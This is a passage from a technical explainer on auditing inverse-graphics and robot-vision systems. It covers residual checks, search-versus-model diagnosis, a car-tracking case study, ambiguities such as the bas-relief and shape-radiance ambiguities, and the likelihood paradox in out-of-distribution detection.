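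The auditor can then render the scene with a program somebody else wrote and recompute the score. This catches mistakes such as a wrong unit, a misplaced camera, or a score that belongs to a different scene. Two correct renderers won't agree exactly, because they may assign a pixel on an object's edge to different surfaces. In the earlier five-pixel example, one such pixel changed the log-likelihood by about 7 nats, so 20 of them could change it by nearly 150. Comparing the renderings pixel by pixel is therefore better than comparing only the totals, because it shows whether they differ slightly along edges, which is normal, or across a whole surface, which suggests a bug.

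The residual shows where the hypothesized scene doesn't match the image, and with depth data its sign suggests why. If the camera measured something nearer than the rendering predicts, an object is probably missing from the scene. If it measured something farther away, the scene may contain a surface that isn't there. A large error at one pixel doesn't show that the scene is wrong, because a camera with the Flexx2's 38,528 pixels and purely Gaussian noise would produce about 100 errors larger than three standard deviations even if the scene were perfect. Those errors would be scattered over the image, whereas a missing object leaves a connected patch.

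A score with an outlier term makes this more exact. Dividing the outlier term by the whole mixture density gives the probability that a reading came from something outside the model. With the settings of the five-pixel example, this probability is 0.07% for a reading that matches exactly, 66% for one that is 8 centimetres off, and nearly 100% for one that is a metre off. The auditor can map these probabilities and look for an explanation of each patch where they are high.

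The auditor can also score a rival scene, preferably one that would change what the robot should do, such as a mug with its handle in the gripper's path. If the reported scene's log score, including the prior, is 2 nats higher than the rival's, the odds are about 7 to 1 in its favor. The rival then has a 12% chance, assuming that these are the only two possibilities and that the model is right. A classifier allows a limited version of this check, because it gives probabilities only to the labels on its list.

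The prior, the renderer and the noise model are separate pieces of code, so the auditor can also test each one against measurements, without running the search. To test the prior, the auditor might count how many mugs on real tables stand upright. To test the renderer, the auditor can place a mug at a measured pose and compare the predicted depth map with an average of several hundred frames, which removes most of the random noise. To test the noise model, the auditor can record a flat surface repeatedly, as Cai and colleagues did, and then repeat the measurement with black and metallic surfaces. If a test fails, the auditor knows which part to repair. An ordinary classifier has no separate part for the camera's noise or the frequency of mugs, so it can't be tested this way.

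### After a mistake: search or model?

When a reported scene turns out to be wrong, the auditor can measure the true scene and score that too. Write Ŝ for the reported scene and S* for the true one. The search failed if

P(image | S*) × P(S*) > P(image | Ŝ) × P(Ŝ)

because the program would have preferred the truth if it had tried it. If the inequality goes the other way, a better search would still have returned a wrong scene, and the fault lies in the prior, the renderer or the likelihood.

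The measured scene that the auditor treats as true also contains errors, and under a sharp likelihood even small ones greatly lower its score. Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels, its measured distance is wrong by 5 millimetres, and the program assumes noise of 3.3 millimetres. The measurement error alone then lowers the "true" scene's log-likelihood by about 1,150 nats. To avoid attributing this drop to the model, the auditor can let the program adjust the measured scene slightly and use the best score nearby.

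Even a good model will sometimes score the truth lower than a wrong answer. For the cylinder with no visible handle, the model gave the cup 60% and the mug 40%. If those probabilities are right, 40% of such objects will be mugs, and the model will score the cup higher for every one of them. A single mistake of this kind is weak evidence against the model, so the auditor has to check many cases to see whether the truth scores lower more often than the model's probabilities imply.

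Researchers have applied this check to stereo vision. *A Comparative Study of Energy Minimization Methods for Markov Random Fields* (Szeliski et al., 2008) compared several ways of minimising the same energies, which amounts to maximising a posterior score. The best methods came within 1% of the lowest possible energy on every benchmark, so a better search could improve the score very little. But in the stereo tests, the true depths had substantially higher energies than the programs' answers, so the model was at fault. This held even when the comparison left out areas visible from only one camera, which the model didn't handle. *Comparison of Graph Cuts with Belief Propagation for Stereo* (Tappen and Freeman) ran two search methods on identical models. One found lower energies, but its answers weren't necessarily closer to the truth.

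Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, use the same idea to diagnose robot planners. Each planner uses a trained world model to predict what the camera would see after a series of actions, and searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. In one simulation, where a disc has to push a T-shaped block into place, the planner failed on 20 of 64 development tasks. In 17 of those failures, its cost function gave a known solution a lower cost than any of the 900 recorded candidates, so most of the failures were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had a lower cost than the best candidate the planner had tried.

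Jia and colleagues then tested whether the Metaworld failures came from the cost function or from the predictions. They measured how well the cost separates successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cost scored 0.94 on the pictures the simulator produced, but only 0.54 on the world model's predictions, so the problem was the predicted pictures. In inverse graphics, this would be like having a good likelihood but a bad renderer.

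The two diagnoses call for different remedies. A search four times larger brought the real outcome closer to the goal only where the check had traced the failure to the search, and the improvement was clear for only one of the world models. On Metaworld, the planner did better without the world model. Averaging the actions from 30 similar demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

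Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnosis has limits. A search failure means the score would have selected a known answer, but it doesn't guarantee that a longer search will find one. The diagnosis can also change with the model. When they stored the block-pushing models' weights at lower precision, the failures became scoring failures. Trying both ways of using the demonstrations also worked as well as relying on the diagnosis to choose between them.

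The sixth check requires a score for any candidate answer, but the answer doesn't have to be a scene. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) applies the check to a trained network that solves mathematical problems by writing out formulas. In 91.6% of the failures on one set of problems, the network gave the correct answer a lower score than its top candidate, so a perfect search would not have fixed them. An image classifier normally computes a score for every label, so all its mistakes come from the scores and none from a failed search.

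### A case study in tracking cars

These checks are easiest to run on a program with a handwritten renderer and a measured noise model, but practical systems often have more learned parts. *Towards generalizable and interpretable three-dimensional tracking with inverse neural rendering* (Ost, Banerjee and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) describes one such system, which tracks cars through video from ordinary colour cameras.

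A trained detector first proposes a 3D box for each car. A generator called GET3D then turns two lists of numbers, one for shape and one for texture, into a textured 3D model. The system renders all the cars, with nearer ones hiding those behind, and compares the result with the photograph. It then takes six gradient steps to reduce the error. The first two change only the texture, the third also changes the position, size, rotation and shape, and the last three change only the shape. To track a car, the system predicts where it will be in the next frame and looks for a match among the newly fitted cars. The match depends on how much the boxes overlap, how far apart their centres are, and how similar their shape and texture numbers are.

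GET3D is itself a trained network that learned what cars look like from ShapeNet, a collection of synthetic 3D models, so an auditor can't read its assumptions the way they could read a rule that mugs stand upright. The auditor can still sample a thousand cars from it and check whether they include enough vans or pickup trucks. It outputs each car as an ordinary mesh, which another program can render. But the score for how well the rendered car matches the photograph combines pixel differences with the output of a second trained network, so recomputing it requires that network too.

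Ost and colleagues tested the system on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings made with six cameras. The table shows the tracking accuracy they measured, a score that is 1 for a perfect tracker and falls when a tracker misses objects, raises false alarms or confuses one object with another.

| Tracker | Trained on nuScenes | Cars | Motorcycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTrack | Yes | 0.692 | 0.531 |
| PF-Track | Yes | 0.622 | 0.448 |
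| QD-3DT | Yes | 0.425 | 0.253 |
| Inverse neural rendering | No | 0.402 | 0.244 |
| AB3DMOT | No | 0.387 | 0.254 |
| CenterTrack | Yes | 0.202 | 0.011 |
| QD-3DT, trained on Waymo | No | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The last row supports the argument for a general model of cars, because a tracker trained on one company's recordings failed on another's. But AB3DMOT, which also had no training on nuScenes, came close to the inverse renderer with the same detector and a simple motion model. Most of the performance therefore seems to come from the detector and the motion model. The text of the journal article and the preprint, *Inverse Neural Rendering for Explainable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024), both give 0.413 for cars, but even that would be only a small improvement on 0.387.

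Ost and colleagues describe the nuScenes and Waymo recordings as completely unseen by their method. GET3D learned only from synthetic objects, but according to the supplement to *Towards generalizable and interpretable three-dimensional tracking with inverse neural rendering*, they tuned the matching weights on nuScenes validation recordings and the image-comparison weights on validation data from both datasets. For Waymo, they show pictures in which the system keeps track of every car but give no error rates.

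The system is also slow. Each optimisation step takes about 0.3 seconds per frame, so six steps take 1.8 seconds. Waymo's cameras record 10 frames per second, so the system is about 18 times too slow to keep up. Ost and colleagues say they haven't optimised the renderer and that it could process the objects and cameras in parallel. They also suggest using the system to label recordings, where speed matters less.

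The rendered cars are most useful when tracking fails. In one example, a white car stands in a truck's shadow, and the system renders it as dark. If the car leaves the shadow in the next frame, the textures may not match and the system may lose track of it. In another example, clouds reflected on a red car become white spots in its paint. In a third, the fitted car is slightly out of place and overlaps the road, so its paint turns asphalt grey. Raindrops and lens flare distort the fitted shapes. An engineer can see these errors in the renderings without studying the network's internal features.

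The rendering alone doesn't show why it is wrong, though. The shadowed car and the misplaced car both come out too dark, but the sixth check would probably tell the two cases apart. GET3D can't represent shadows, so a white rendering of the shadowed car would match the photograph worse than a dark one, and the fault would lie in the model. For the misplaced car, the right colour in the right position should match better than the grey rendering, which would mean that the search had failed. More optimisation might then help with the misplaced car but not with the shadowed one. Ost and colleagues give examples of both failures but don't run this test or count how often each occurs.

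Other checks are weaker here than they would be for a depth scorer such as 3DP3. The system compares colours only inside the outlines of the rendered cars, so a pedestrian the detector missed adds no error to the score. As the formula is written, deleting every car would reduce the pixel error to zero, so the score is useless for judging whether a car is there. The pixel error is also large when the fit is working. The supplement reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.1 decibels after optimisation, which is a typical error of about 18% of the full brightness range, compared with 23% before it. Ost and colleagues say that the renderings closely resemble the photographs, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

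A distance rule is easy to apply to the fitted cars, but their positions were off by an average of 1.21 metres, slightly worse than AB3DMOT's 1.16. With errors that large, a report that the nearest car is 2.5 metres away gives little assurance that nothing is within 2 metres.

The supplement gives the weights for box overlap, appearance and distance that the system uses to match cars between frames, so an auditor should be able to work out why it matched two cars. But the distance term in the printed formula is always zero, presumably because of a misprint. Ost and colleagues have released their code, so an auditor can check there what the tracker calculates.

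### What a trained classifier offers

None of the six checks measures how often the system will be wrong, which may be the first thing a buyer asks. Testing on images held out of training measures this directly, and the tester doesn't need to understand the network. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 300 independently chosen images, its true error rate is probably below 1%, since a classifier with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time.

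A classifier's test accuracy applies only to images like those in the test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by closely following the procedure used to build ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. An error rate also doesn't show which images a classifier will get wrong, whereas a residual measures how far a rendering differs from the particular image being explained.

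A classifier's confidence can give some guidance about individual images. It is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that many networks of the time were overconfident, and that dividing a network's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out images largely fixed this. An engineer could do the same to the log scores of an explicit system, which are often overconfident too. But the correction may not hold when conditions change. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that calibration got worse as they distorted the images more, even for networks that were well calibrated on ordinary test images.

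Attribution maps are the closest thing a classifier has to a visual explanation. They shade each pixel by how much it contributed to the answer, and the simplest kind uses the gradient of the label's score with respect to the pixel. These maps can reveal shortcuts. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found a classifier that recognised horses partly from a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. To confirm this, they added the tag to a picture of a car, and the classifier labelled it a horse.

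Without such a test, a convincing map may reveal little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still looked similar after the higher layers were randomised. They outlined the object, much as a simple edge detector would, although the network could no longer recognise it.

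Later papers question how much this test proves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that some of the results may come from the choice of images and tasks. Maps for a good network and a bad one may look alike because the object is the only thing in the picture worth highlighting. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Strong signals from the lower layers tend to remain strong, so a faithful map might change only partly. They also show that uninformative maps can pass the test easily.

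These replies are good reasons not to rank attribution methods by this test alone. But they don't restore much confidence in a map that hasn't been tested another way, such as by altering the highlighted pixels. Even a faithful map shows which pixels influenced the answer, not which pixels conflict with it, as a residual does.

### Which checks need an explicit scene?

An auditor can check much more when a trained network estimates poses than when it outputs only labels.

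| Check | Network that outputs labels | Network that outputs poses | Explicit scene with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a distance rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Re-render and recompute the score | No | Rendering only, given 3D models | Yes |
| Inspect the residual | No | Yes, given 3D models | Yes |
| Score a rival | Only labels on its list | If someone adds a score | Any scene the renderer can draw |
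| Test the prior, renderer and noise model | No | Only if someone adds them | Yes |
| Score the truth after a mistake | Yes, but there is no search to blame | If someone adds a score | Yes |
| Measure errors on held-out images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test calibration | Yes | If it gives probabilities | If it gives probabilities |
| Draw an attribution map | Yes | Yes | For any trained parts |

The first three checks therefore require a description of the scene, but the system doesn't have to find that description by rendering. An engineer could take a pose from Co-op, render the object's 3D model in that pose, and compare the result with a depth map. To turn the differences into odds between rival scenes, the engineer would also need a prior and a tested noise model, and developing those is much of the work of building an explicit scorer.

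## Does a close fit show that the scene is right?

When a reported scene leaves almost no residual, an auditor learns that the scene could have produced the recording. But other scenes might have produced it too, and the program may be unable to describe the true one.

### The same picture from different scenes

Suppose a delivery robot's colour camera sees a person who is 1.8 metres tall and 18 metres away. A 0.9-metre figure 9 metres away fills the same angle, about 5.7 degrees, because 1.8/18 and 0.9/9 are both 0.1. If the figure is a good copy, the camera records the same pixels for both. The two scenes then have the same likelihood L, which cancels:

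P(person | image) / P(figure | image) = [L × P(person)] / [L × P(figure)] = P(person) / P(figure)

On a street where life-size people outnumber half-size figures by 1,000 to 1, the probability that the image shows a life-size person is 99.9%. In a shop where figures outnumber customers by four to one, the probability for the same image is 20%, even though the residual is just as small.

The surroundings can help. If the camera is 1.5 metres above level ground, the person's feet appear 4.8 degrees below the horizon, while those of a figure standing on the ground at 9 metres appear 9.5 degrees below it. To match the person exactly, the figure would have to stand on something 0.75 metres high. A program that models the ground can use the difference in angle, unless a wall or a parked car hides the feet.

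A depth reading helps more. Suppose the sensor has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, plus a 5% outlier term spread over 40 metres. A reading of 9.0 metres has a density of 7.58 per metre if the figure is there. If the person is there instead, the reading has to be an outlier, with a density of 0.00125 per metre. This ratio of about 6,000 to 1 outweighs the street's prior odds and gives the figure a probability of 86%. A second reading of 9.0 metres would raise the odds to about 37,000 to 1, but only if its error is independent of the first, and a patch of fog could cause both errors.

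The robot could also move. If it rolls half a metre sideways, the direction to something 9 metres away changes by 3.2 degrees, and the direction to something 18 metres away changes by 1.6 degrees. It has to know how far it rolled, because rolling a metre would change the direction to a person 18 metres away as much as rolling half a metre would change the direction to a figure 9 metres away.

If the robot can do neither, it can at least report both scenes. A program that returns only the best scene reports a person 18 metres away. The full posterior also includes a 0.1% chance that something is 9 metres away. Given that chance, the robot should slow down if a collision would be more than 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

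The American scientist Adelbert Ames designed the Ames room in the 1940s to exploit the same ambiguity. One back corner is much farther from the peephole than the other, and the floor, walls and windows are distorted so that every edge lies on the same line of sight from the peephole as it would in a rectangular room. The room therefore looks rectangular through the peephole, and a person who walks from one back corner to the other seems to grow or shrink. Stepping away from the peephole reveals the true shape, because the lines of sight match from only that point.

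### The bas-relief theorem

Somebody has to build an Ames room, but ordinary objects can be ambiguous too. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, explain why a shallow carving can look fully rounded from the front. Write the depth of a surface at each image point as f(x, y), and consider a second surface:

f̄(x, y) = λf(x, y) + μx + νy, with λ > 0

The number λ flattens or stretches the surface, while μ and ν tilt it. The theorem applies to matte surfaces lit by distant lights and viewed along parallel lines of sight, which is a good approximation when the object is far from the camera. If the surface's albedo, the fraction of light it reflects at each point, changes in a particular way along with its shape, then for any arrangement of lights on either the original or the transformed surface, there is an arrangement on the other that gives an identical picture,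 including the shadows.

The proof for the shading is short. The brightness of a lit point is the dot product b · s. Here b is a vector perpendicular to the surface whose length is the albedo, and s points towards the light and has a length equal to the light's strength. Multiplying every b by an invertible matrix G, and s by the inverse of G's transpose, leaves the product unchanged:

(Gb) · (G⁻ᵀs) = b · s

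Most choices of G give a set of directions that no continuous surface could have. Belhumeur and colleagues show that the only choices that give a surface are those in the λ, μ, ν family.

Suppose a sculptor halves the depth of a head (λ = 0.5, μ = ν = 0). A light that was 45 degrees from the line of sight has to move to about 63 degrees and become 58% stronger. Points that originally sloped at 45 degrees need paint that is 21% darker, and points that faced the camera keep their colour. A camera in front then records the same picture of the flattened head as it did of the original.

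Taking more photographs from the same place under different lights doesn't help, because the theorem holds for any number of photographs. Small movements don't help much either. In one demonstration by Belhumeur and colleagues, turning a normal head by 5 degrees gave nearly the same image as turning a flattened one by 7 degrees or an elongated one by 3.5. A large change of viewpoint reveals the shape, as does reliable knowledge of the light or the albedo. Close-up views with strong perspective also help, although Kriegman and Belhumeur found that even under perspective, a four-parameter family of shapes can cast the same shadows.

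### Preferring scenes that don't need a coincidence

Some of the competing scenes produce the image only if the camera or the light is in exactly the right place. The generic-view principle favours scenes that don't depend on such a coincidence. For instance, a wire-frame cube looks like a plain square only from a position where its front edges hide all the others, so a viewer who sees a square should infer a square.

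Freeman (1993), in *Exploiting the Generic Viewpoint Assumption*, turned the principle into a calculation. He averages over the things that the viewer doesn't need to know, such as the direction of the light, and finds that the posterior is approximately a product of three terms:

P(scene | image) ∝ fit to the image × prior × genericity

With one unknown v and a perfect fit, the genericity term is 1/√(Σᵢ (∂fᵢ/∂v)²), where fᵢ is the predicted brightness of pixel i. If a small change in the light would greatly alter the picture, the derivatives are large and the scene gets a low probability. The earlier mug-and-cup example used the same idea, since only one-sixth of the mug's angles hid its handle.

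In one of Freeman's examples, a bump lit from the left, a dimple lit from the right, and several tube-like shapes lit from other directions all fit an image of a shaded blob equally well. The tubes were only 23% to 30% as probable as the bump, because each had to line up with its light. In another example, the scene that best fit a noisy image was not the most probable one. A flat surface under grazing light reproduced the image better than a more rounded surface did, and the usual preference for smoothness also gave it the better prior. The rounded surface was still more probable, because the flat one needed its light in a very precise position.

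The principle narrows the possibilities but doesn't reduce them to one. The bump and the dimple remain equally probable. When Freeman used the principle to estimate the height of the relief on a nickel, the most probable height was about right, but heights spanning a factor of 64 were at least half as probable. In the title of *The generic viewpoint constraint resolves the generalized bas relief ambiguity* (2000), "resolves" can only mean ranking the members of the bas-relief family by probability, because they can produce identical images. The ranking will be wrong when somebody has arranged the coincidence, as Ames did by making people look through a peephole.

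### When the real object isn't on the list

In all these cases, the true scene was among the candidates. Suppose instead that a program's only candidates are mugs and handleless cups, and that its depth camera is pointed at a jug. The jug covers 1,000 pixels, and the camera's noise has a standard deviation of 3.3 millimetres. The best-fitting mug has a typical error of 10 millimetres, and the best-fitting cup has one of 11.

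In the plain Gaussian score, the sum of squared errors divided by the noise variance is about 9,180 for the mug and 11,110 for the cup. The mug leads by half the difference, about 960 nats, so the program reports a mug with near certainty. But a correct scene's sum would average 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The mug's sum is more than 180 standard deviations above that average, so its absolute fit is very poor even though its fit relative to the cup is good.

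A scene's fit affects the posterior only relative to the fit of other scenes, so programs can leave out P(image). Freeman leaves out the constant in his formula for the same reason.

A posterior predictive check tests the absolute fit. The program draws a scene from the posterior, simulates a depth map from it with the assumed noise, and measures the misfit of both the simulated and the real depth map. It repeats this many times and counts how often the simulated misfit is at least as large as the real one. For the jug, a thousand simulations would give misfit totals near 1,000 and none near 9,180, so the auditor would know that something in the model is wrong.

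Whether a check catches an error depends on what it measures. Suppose the program misses a tile 6.6 millimetres thick that covers 30 of the camera's 38,528 pixels. The tile raises the expected total squared error by 120, which is less than half of the total's normal standard deviation of 278, so the total looks normal. But the average error over those 30 pixels is 11 standard errors from zero. A check for connected patches of error would find the tile easily, even after correcting for the thousands of patches it examines.

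The check can also fail if the program inferred the noise level from the same image. It could interpret the jug as a mug seen by a camera with 10-millimetre noise, and simulations with that much noise would have total errors as large as the real one. The auditor should therefore use a separately measured noise level or look for patches of error, since independent noise doesn't produce a jug-shaped patch.

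A hypothesis can pass the check even if the real object was not on the list of candidates. A plaster egg's depth map can match a real egg's to within the camera's noise, so no test on the depth map alone will tell them apart.

### Giving the program an "unknown object"

After a failed check, the program still has to report something. One remedy is to add an "unknown object" to the list. The outlier term does something similar for single pixels, but an unknown object can account for a whole connected surface.

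In the jug example, the unknown object might have a depth anywhere in a 20-centimetre range at each pixel. That gives each reading a density of 5 per metre, or a log density of 1.6. The average log density would be 4.3 for the correct shape and 0.2 for the best mug. Over 1,000 pixels, the unknown object scores about 1,400 nats higher than the mug, which is enough to favour it even if its prior probability is only 1%. If the program later learns the jug's shape, the jug will score about 2,700 nats higher than the unknown object.

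With these settings, the program chooses the unknown object only when the best known shape has a typical error above roughly 8 millimetres. It would still report a jug as a mug if the mug shape fit with a smaller error than that. A tighter prior on unknown surfaces, such as a preference for smooth ones, would lower this threshold. For a rule about keeping a safe distance, the name may not matter, because the robot can avoid an unknown object at 1.2 metres as easily as a jug.

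### A generator that can fit anything

The hypothesis of an unknown object scores lower than a correct known shape because it spreads its probability over so many possible depth maps. Programs that search only for the closest fit omit this penalty, and a flexible enough generator can then reproduce the images with almost any shape.

Neural radiance fields, or NeRFs, show how this happens. A NeRF is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns an opacity and a colour. The opacity depends only on the point, but the colour can also depend on the direction, which lets the NeRF represent shiny surfaces. To predict a pixel, a renderer combines the colours and opacities along the line of sight. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match a set of photographs taken from known positions.

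In *NeRF++*, Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020) explain that a model can match the photographs of a scene while getting its shape wrong, which they call the shape-radiance ambiguity. One could replace the whole scene with a sphere, find where the line of sight from each pixel of each photograph meets it, and give that point the pixel's colour when seen from that direction. The sphere would then reproduce every photograph perfectly. To demonstrate the ambiguity, they forced a NeRF to represent a toy-like synthetic bulldozer as a sphere and trained the colours on 50 images. It reproduced those images very well but failed on new views.

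Ordinary NeRFs usually avoid this, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason. A wrong shape needs colours that change abruptly with viewing direction, but the network tends to produce colours that change smoothly, because it receives the direction late and in less detail than the position. When they replaced this design with a standard network that treats position and direction alike, the typical error on views outside the range of the training photographs rose by about 30% in one scene and more than doubled in another.

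So a NeRF has something like a prior against the sphere, but it is a side effect of the network's layout rather than a stated assumption that an auditor could test. It also doesn't always work. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) shows a reconstruction with visible surface defects, especially where the colour varies strongly with direction, and concludes that accurate shapes require further constraints. *Reducing Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in Radiance Fields with a Closed-Form Color Estimation Method* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2023) adds such a constraint. Its method renders the scene using only its opacity, with colours calculated by formula instead of trained freely, and penalises shapes for which this rendering is poor. The paper reports that this makes the shapes more accurate.

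In principle, a full Bayesian calculation would also reject the sphere, because it would average the fit over all the colours the sphere might have, and almost none of them look like photographs of a bulldozer. That average is hard to compute for a large network, so a more practical test is to keep some photographs out of training and see whether the model predicts them. The held-out views should be well away from the training views because, as Zhang and colleagues note, if the training views are extremely dense, even the sphere could predict the views in between.

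A rigid mug model is much less flexible than a NeRF. Once the mug's shape is fixed, the program can adjust only the six numbers of its pose, and no pose will make the mug match 1,000 depth readings from a jug. The same small residual is therefore much stronger evidence for the mug than for the NeRF's shape.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar pictures

P(image), the divisor that programs leave out, seems like it could be a useful warning signal. If nothing in the model makes an image probable, P(image) should be low, and the system could signal that it needs help. Deep generative models are networks that learn a probability density over whole images from examples, usually without representing a scene explicitly. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using such a density to detect unfamiliar inputs.

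In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea and found that it can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured its likelihood for new CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that the model had never seen. The table also gives results for a Glow trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST). The scores are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

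| Training set | New images of the familiar kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the average log-likelihood of the house numbers was about 2,300 nats higher. A test that flagged images with low likelihood would have flagged the animals and vehicles but not the house numbers. Two other kinds of model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, had the same problem. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. A Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

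Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that the two sets have similar average pixel values but SVHN's house numbers vary less around the average. The CIFAR-10 photographs became more likely when the researchers made them greyer, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

A simple case shows why a blank image can have a higher probability density than a typical one. In this case, an image is 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. The density is highest where every number is zero, and the log density there is about 1,500 nats above that of a typical sample. But a sample will practically never fall near that point, because the squares of its numbers add up to about 3,072, give or take 78.

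*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes rejecting inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. This test is close to a posterior predictive check, and it caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. It can't catch unfamiliar images whose likelihood is in the normal range.

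### Later explanations and repairs

It might seem that a better-trained model would solve the problem. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, cite work by Le Lan and Dinh showing that it can occur even if the model has learned the training distribution perfectly. They also use an equation from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem that helps explain this. If P is the familiar distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and p the model, then

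average log p on P − average log p on Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, a measure of how varied the images are, and KL measures how far a distribution is from the model. For a perfect model, KL(P‖p) is zero. Suppose the unfamiliar images are far from the model, with KL(Q‖p) equal to 1,000 nats, but have 3,000 nats less entropy than the familiar ones. They still score 2,000 nats higher on average. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also reports that the problem is worst when the new data are simpler than the training data.

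Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) give a related explanation in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a very thin region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability. In a version of their example, only one sample in 1,000 comes from the thin region, yet its peak density is ten times that of the main region. Simple images tend to lie in such thin regions because they vary in fewer ways. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an image as familiar only if its likelihood is high and the model also allows many directions of variation around it. They report that this matches or beats the best earlier methods using the same models.

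Other fixes compare the likelihood with that from a second, more general model, or correct it for how well the image compresses. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) applies likelihood to a network's internal representations instead of pixels. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models, scored layer by layer, mostly detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. If that holds up, fitting the familiar images more closely can make a model worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

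Kim and Yoon's own fix casts the most doubt on using likelihood to detect unfamiliar images. They use a separate pretrained network to measure how much an image resembles the training images, add more random noise to images that resemble them less, and then calculate the likelihood. With this method, familiar images received higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones on ten pairs of datasets. But it worked about as well when they removed the image and gave the model only the noise. The pretrained network was therefore distinguishing the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones, and the likelihood was measuring little more than the amount of noise.

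*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most earlier fixes for reducing the model's response to one or a few numbers. Its alternative keeps the responses from every part of the model but evaluates images in batches, which makes it less useful for a robot that has to react to a single frame.

None of these experiments used a graphics program with an explicit scene, but such a program can have a similar problem. The depth camera that Cai and colleagues measured is noisier on steeply tilted surfaces. Even when the scene is exactly right, a surface 2 metres away scores 0.9 nats more per pixel at a tilt of 15 degrees than at 60 degrees, or about 900 nats more over 1,000 pixels. A fixed alarm threshold would therefore tend to reject steep surfaces rather than unfamiliar ones. A predictive check avoids this because it compares each recording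 with simulations of the same scene, which have the same tilt and noise level.

### What a close fit does establish

A close fit shows that the reported scene is one of the possible scenes whose renderings match the recording to within the sensor's noise. If the renderer and the noise model are right, the true scene is almost certainly one of them too. Anything these scenes all share is then almost certainly true of the real scene, but the report may be wrong about any detail that varies among them, however small the residual.

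When the delivery robot has only its colour camera and the feet are out of sight, the set of scenes that fit the image includes both the person at 18 metres and the figure at 9. They share a direction, an outline and an angular height of 5.7 degrees, so the image supports those facts but not the distance. A reliable depth reading removes one of the two scenes, but the set still includes scenes that differ in what is hidden behind the person or figure.

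The set also includes scenes with objects that aren't in the program's library. Before the robot can rely on a rule that nothing is within 10 metres, somebody has to show that every scene in the set obeys it, including these, and not just find one that does.

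## Can a fit be turned into a certificate?

A program that reports one well-fitting scene has shown only that such a scene exists. To rule out other scenes, it needs a certificate, which is evidence supplied with the output that an independent checker can verify without repeating the search. Researchers have built certificates for pose estimators and for probabilistic programs (code that defines a probability distribution by making random choices), but these certificates don't all establish the same thing. One proves that no other pose would score better, though the pose may still be wrong. Others show that a pose is close to the true one, that a program has calculated its probabilities correctly, or that a set of poses will contain the true one at a chosen rate.

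### Proving that no pose scores better

Many pose estimators match points on an object's 3D model with points that a sensor recorded, then look for the pose that brings the pairs together. Some of the matches are usually wrong. Yang and Carlone (2021), in *Certifiably Optimal Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, limit the damage by minimising this cost:

cost(pose) = Σᵢ min(rᵢ²/β², 1)

Here rᵢ is the remaining distance between the points of pair i, and β is the largest distance the engineer accepts for a correct match. A wrong match adds 1 to the cost, however wrong it is. Much like a depth likelihood with an outlier term, the cost assumes that correct matches have Gaussian errors and that wrong ones are spread evenly.

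The minimum is hard to find because the program has to choose which matches to treat as correct, and even 20 matches allow about a million combinations. One fast method, RANSAC, fits poses to small random groups of matches and keeps the pose that agrees with the most other matches. But fast methods can miss the best pose, and their output doesn't show when this has happened.

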